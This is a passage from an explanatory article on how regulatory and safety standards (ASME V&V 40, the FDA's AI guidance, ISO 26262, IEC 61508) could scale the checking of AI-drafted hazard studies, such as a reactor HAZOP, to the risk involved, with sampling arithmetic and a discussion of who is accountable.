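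But the engineer still sees the AI's hazards before she has made her own list, so she is reviewing a draft, and framing, attention and doubt could all affect her. An abstract with the same title, *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, reports an evaluation on one limited case of people and robots working together in manufacturing. A structured workflow built on these principles produced a better list of hazards than an ordinary language model and took less expert effort than traditional workshops, but its list was less complete than that of experts working without AI.

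The abstract gives no figures, so a company can't tell whether the saved effort would justify the missed hazards. It could reduce the risk by having the engineer list the hazards she sees between the first and second phases, after she has corrected the description but before the AI suggests anything. This would take some of the time saved, so the company could limit it to the parts of the system where a missed hazard could kill someone.

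## Rules that already tie the amount of checking to the risk

A company that wants to check AI drafts most carefully where a mistake could kill someone can borrow a method from existing rules. Regulators and standards bodies have dealt with the same problem in simulations and software tools for years, and they ask for more evidence when the risk is higher.

### ASME V&V 40: how much a decision depends on a model

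In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard now called VVUQ 40, for computer models of medical devices, such as a simulation of whether part of a knee implant will crack. ASME (2026) explains that a model should be more credible the more a decision relies on it and the worse the consequences would be if that decision were wrong.

Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, describe the process, which has six steps:

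1. **State the question of interest.** This is the decision that the model should help with.
2. **Define the context of use.** The company writes down what the model will do and what other evidence it will use.
3. **Rate the model risk.** This combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision.
4. **Set credibility goals.** The higher the risk, the more evidence the model needs.
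5. **Collect the evidence.** Verification shows that the software solves its equations correctly. Validation compares its results with measurements. Applicability asks how close those measurements are to the intended use.
6. **Decide whether the evidence is enough.**

Crater would have failed on applicability, because the foam that hit Columbia was 400 times larger than anything NASA had tested. *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists 13 factors to examine in the fifth step, from bugs in the code to mistakes by the person running it.

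V&V 40 leaves the risk rating to each organisation, so a company could save money by rating a high risk as medium. NASA's standard for models instead prescribes a level of checking for each level of risk, according to NAFEMS's *I have not failed. I've just found 10,000 ways that won't work*.

Barna Szabó, who works for a simulation software company, argues in *Trustworthiness in simulation* that following such standards shows that a company did the right activities, but not that the predictions are reliable enough for the decision. A company can partly meet this objection by setting a numerical goal in the fourth step, such as requiring a hazard tool to find 95 of 100 known hazards.

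### The FDA's version for AI

In *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adapts this method for AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance's first three steps match those of V&V 40. The company then plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

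ASME wrote V&V 40 for physics-based models, so the FDA borrowed only its early steps. For evidence, the FDA asks about the AI model's design, training data and test results. It may want very little of this for a low-risk model and all of it for a high-risk one.

The guidance gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the model risk is high.

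In the second, an AI camera system checks how full every vial of an injectable drug is. The consequence is again high, because a wrong volume could lead to a medication error. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

The consequence rating does not depend on how the company uses the model. Adding an independent check can lower the model's influence on the decision, but the decision is just as serious.

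The guidance excludes AI that only helps to write a regulatory submission, provided this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. By the same test, a model that proposes the hazards in a hazard study would need much more evidence than one that only tidies the wording of a finished study.

The guidance is not binding and would not become binding if the FDA finalised it. In mid-2026, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described it as a draft. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had left. Tala Fakhouri, a contact for the draft when it came out, told Bilodeau it was unclear who was leading the agency's AI work. In November, an FDA web page (2026) described a regulatory framework for the technology as a key priority.

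### Two standards for software tools

ISO 26262, the car-safety standard behind the ASIL ratings, also has rules for the software that engineers use during development. They start with two questions. Could a fault in the tool introduce a safety-related error, or fail to detect one? If so, how likely is it that something else in the process would prevent or catch the error? The answers determine the tool confidence level (TCL):

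| Confidence that the process prevents or catches the error | Tool cannot cause or miss a safety-related error | Tool can |
|---|---|---|
| High | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| Medium | TCL1 | TCL2 |
| Low or unknown | TCL1 | TCL3 |

The name "tool confidence level" (TCL) is confusing, because a higher level means the tool needs more evidence. A tool at TCL1 needs none. At TCL2 and TCL3, the company can use the tool's track record, an assessment of how its maker developed it, validation tests, or proof that the maker followed a safety standard. For parts rated ASIL D, ISO 26262 favours the last two over the track record.

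IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, including the automatic trips in chemical plants. It sorts development tools into three classes:

- **T1:** The tool's output does not contribute to the safety system's program. A text editor is an example.
- **T2:** The tool tests or verifies the design or program, so it could miss an error but not create one.
- **T3:** The tool's output contributes to the program, as a compiler's does.

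For T2 and T3 tools, the company must assess how far it relies on the tool and how the tool could fail. For T3 tools, it also needs evidence that the tool meets its specification.

Read literally, these definitions would probably put an AI that drafts a HAZOP in T1, with text editors, because it writes no code. But engineers use the HAZOP to decide which trips to build. If the draft leaves out a runaway reaction and nobody notices, the plant may have no trip for it, however well the other trips are programmed.

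### A reactor HAZOP and an equipment list

Suppose a company has an AI draft a HAZOP of a pressurised reactor that could burst. It also has the AI list the equipment on a P&ID for an early cost estimate, and ordinary software checks the list against the tags on the drawing. The table gives ratings for both tasks. These ratings are analogies, because ASME wrote its scheme for medical devices and ISO wrote the other for cars.

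| | HAZOP: team only reviews the draft | HAZOP: team completes its own study first | Equipment list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a wrong decision | High | High | Low |
| Influence of the AI | High | Low | Low |
| **Model risk (V&V 40, FDA)** | **High** | **Medium** | **Low** |
| Could the AI cause or miss a safety-related error? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confidence that the process catches the error | Low, for missing rows | High | Not needed |
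| **Tool confidence level (ISO 26262)** | **TCL3** | **TCL1** | **TCL1** |

The schemes give different results for the second column. ISO 26262 requires no evidence about the tool, because the team's own study should expose the tool's errors. V&V 40 still rates the risk as medium, because a reactor accident could kill people. The medium rating is the safer guide, since a tired team might accept a wrong AI suggestion even after finishing its own analysis.

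In the first column, V&V 40 would require strong evidence that the AI finds the hazards of reactors like this one. The company would need expert HAZOPs of similar reactors that the model had not seen in training. Liang and Sin found that such studies are scarce, so it may be easier to reduce the AI's influence than to prove that it is good enough.

The low rating for the equipment list applies only to the cost estimate. If someone later orders relief valves from the list, the context of use has changed and the company has to rate the task again. The tag comparison would find a missing valve but not one of the wrong size.

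### What a clean sample proves

A reviewer might hope to save time by checking a random sample. Suppose she draws 30 of a draft's 200 rows and finds them all sound. If 17 of the 200 rows were wrong, the chance that all 17 would be among the 170 she didn't check is

(170/200) × (169/199) × … × (154/184) ≈ 5.6%

With 18 wrong rows, the chance falls to 4.6%. At 95% confidence, the draft could therefore still contain up to 17 wrong rows. Larger samples give a tighter limit but soon take most of the day:

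| Rows checked, all sound | Wrong rows still possible (95% confidence) | Time at 2.4 minutes a row |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17 | 1.2 hours |
| 78 | 5 | 3.1 hours |
| 155 | 1 | 6.2 hours |
| 191 | 0 | 7.6 hours |

These limits assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong row she sees. If she recognises only 80% of them, there could be up to about 22 wrong rows even when she finds none in a sample of 30. The sample also cannot show whether any rows are missing, or how many.

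In the FDA's vial example, a sample from each batch would quickly reveal a machine that underfilled every vial. But if 1% of the vials were underfilled and the camera missed them, by the same arithmetic a sample of 20 would include one only about 18% of the time. For scattered errors like these, the manufacturer relies on the AI more than the "low" influence rating suggests.

Sampling works well for the equipment list, where a few wrong entries would only slightly distort a cost estimate. For the reactor, the reviewer should check every row that could involve a burst or a toxic release, and sample the rest.

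### Where language models don't fit

The schemes assume that a tool tested today will behave the same way tomorrow. A compiler usually does, but a language model's output varies between runs, so a company has to test it repeatedly. To show with 95% confidence that the model lists a particular hazard at least 95% of the time, the company would need 59 successful runs in a row.

Those results apply only to the version tested. Under ISO 26262, a tool's track record counts only for the same version. IEC 61508 requires companies to qualify each new version, though they can reuse earlier evidence if the changes are small. A company that uses a language model online may not know what the provider has changed, so it cannot easily argue that a change was small. It should use a fixed version where the provider offers one, and repeat a standard set of tests before switching to a new one. The FDA's draft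 calls for maintenance throughout a model's life, because the model's performance can change when new inputs differ from the training data.

ISO 26262 also describes tool errors as malfunctions. That word covers a compiler that translates a program incorrectly, but it may not cover a language model that lists only 28 of a reactor's 40 hazards, because the model has still produced plausible text, as its developers intended. A company that took the word literally could argue that the model had not malfunctioned and so needed no evidence of reliability.

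One remedy is to write a specification that the draft can be checked against, such as one requiring an entry for every combination of pipe, parameter and guide word. A draft that meets it could still omit hazards. Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for vehicle functions that are unsafe even though nothing has broken. Similarly, an omission by a hazard-drafting tool should count as a tool error even if the software ran without faults.

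ISO and IEC have begun to address AI directly in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. The report distinguishes AI that runs inside a safety system from AI that engineers use only to develop one. It also discusses whether existing safety standards are enough to assess the technology. ISO and IEC intend a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn this guidance into requirements, with further guidance and worked examples. It was still in development in 2025, so a company should check its status before citing it in a safety case.

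The FDA is considering another approach for medical devices that use generative AI. Its August discussion paper (FDA, 2026) suggests rating their risk on two axes and testing their competence in a way loosely modelled on the training and assessment of doctors. A device would first take benchmark tests and then have to perform well in clinical use. This approach would suit a HAZOP tool better than checking its equations would, but an AI tool, unlike a doctor, may be replaced by a new version a few months after it passes.

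### Who answers for the result

None of these schemes makes the AI responsible. At US plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety rule requires a team with expertise in engineering and process operations to perform the hazard analysis. At least one member must be an employee with experience of that process, and one must know the analysis method. The rule does not prohibit the team from using an AI draft, but the AI cannot take the place of either person.

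Licensed engineers are also responsible for the documents they seal. The model law from NCEES, the council of US licensing boards, defines "responsible charge" as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work. Under NCEES's model rules, engineers may not seal documents that were not prepared under their responsible charge. An engineer who chose the inputs, set the scope and worked through the important hazards herself could make a good case that she had that control, and a much stronger one than an engineer who spent a day reading a finished draft.

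A recent FDA case suggests how regulators will respond to a company that blames its software. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* describes an April 2026 warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications, manufacturing procedures and control records. Inspectors found gaps in how the company had validated its process. Its representatives reportedly said they did not know about the validation requirement because the AI had not told them. The FDA still held the manufacturer responsible.

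John Challenger, who chairs the Contracts Committee of the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), says in *Is AI a 'Ghost in the Machine'?* that all future IChemE standard contracts will include guidance on the risks and ethics of AI, and that an online addendum covers existing ones. In a discussion reported in IChemE's *The use of AI and machine learning in process plant operation* (2024), specialists noted that Britain had no regulatory framework for judging whether AI was safe to use in plant control. They expected that engineers would need to get better at questioning what AI produces.

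In practice, it can still be unclear who is responsible for an error. *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues, 2025) points out that as tools become less predictable, errors get harder to trace to something the user did. A wrong answer from a calculator usually means that someone pressed the wrong key, but a language model might have answered the same prompt correctly the day before. The company should therefore record the model version, the prompt, the original draft, and the name of the engineer who approved each part.

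Göpfert and colleagues also expect people to check less as AI makes fewer errors, which could cancel much of the improvement. Suppose a new model cuts the share of wrong rows in a 200-row draft from 10% to 2%, but reviewers become less careful and catch only 20% of them instead of 80%. The number of wrong rows that survive review falls only from 4 to 3.2. If the remaining errors are also harder to recognise, the plant may be no safer.

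### When checking costs as much as the work

Sean Moran, a chemical engineer who investigates failed designs, doubts that AI drafts save time. In *The Hidden Risks of Engineering Without Proper Checking*, published in Process Industry Informer, he writes that anyone who checked every number as thoroughly as the chatbots advise would have finished sooner by doing the design themselves. He also argues that checking a design is itself design work, and that only people who could do the work without these tools should use them.

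He is right about the reactor, where the team still has to do its own HAZOP. Reading the AI's version afterwards is worthwhile because it might include a hazard the team missed, not because it saves time.

But his argument does not apply to every draft. Software can check a mass balance, or compare an equipment list with a drawing, much faster than a person could write the balance or the list. Other checks cost more than they save. If a reviewer costs $1,000 a day, spending 2.4 minutes on one entry costs $5. If 2% of the entries in the cost estimate are wrong and each error costs $100, the check saves at most $2 on average.

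*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) adds that a company should compare an AI's risk with its benefits and with the risk of existing practice, which is never zero. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle that requires companies to keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. The paper applies the principle to software that classifies X-ray images of welds, and uses the value of information to decide what further information to collect. Another inspection is worth paying for only if its result could change what the company does. Human HAZOP teams also miss hazards, so refusing any AI help because the AI is imperfect could make a plant less safe.

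Moran's point about who should use the tools is harder to answer, because the people who can work without them may be getting scarcer. Jogia, Alexander and Garnett (2024), in *Skills and expertise required by chemical engineers to adopt new technologies*, cite some evidence that experts are leaving the chemical industry and show how long it takes to train a replacement. The US rule can require a team with the right expertise, but it doesn't ensure that there are enough experts to form one. If a company gives all its routine drafting to AI, its junior engineers may never get the practice they need to join that team.
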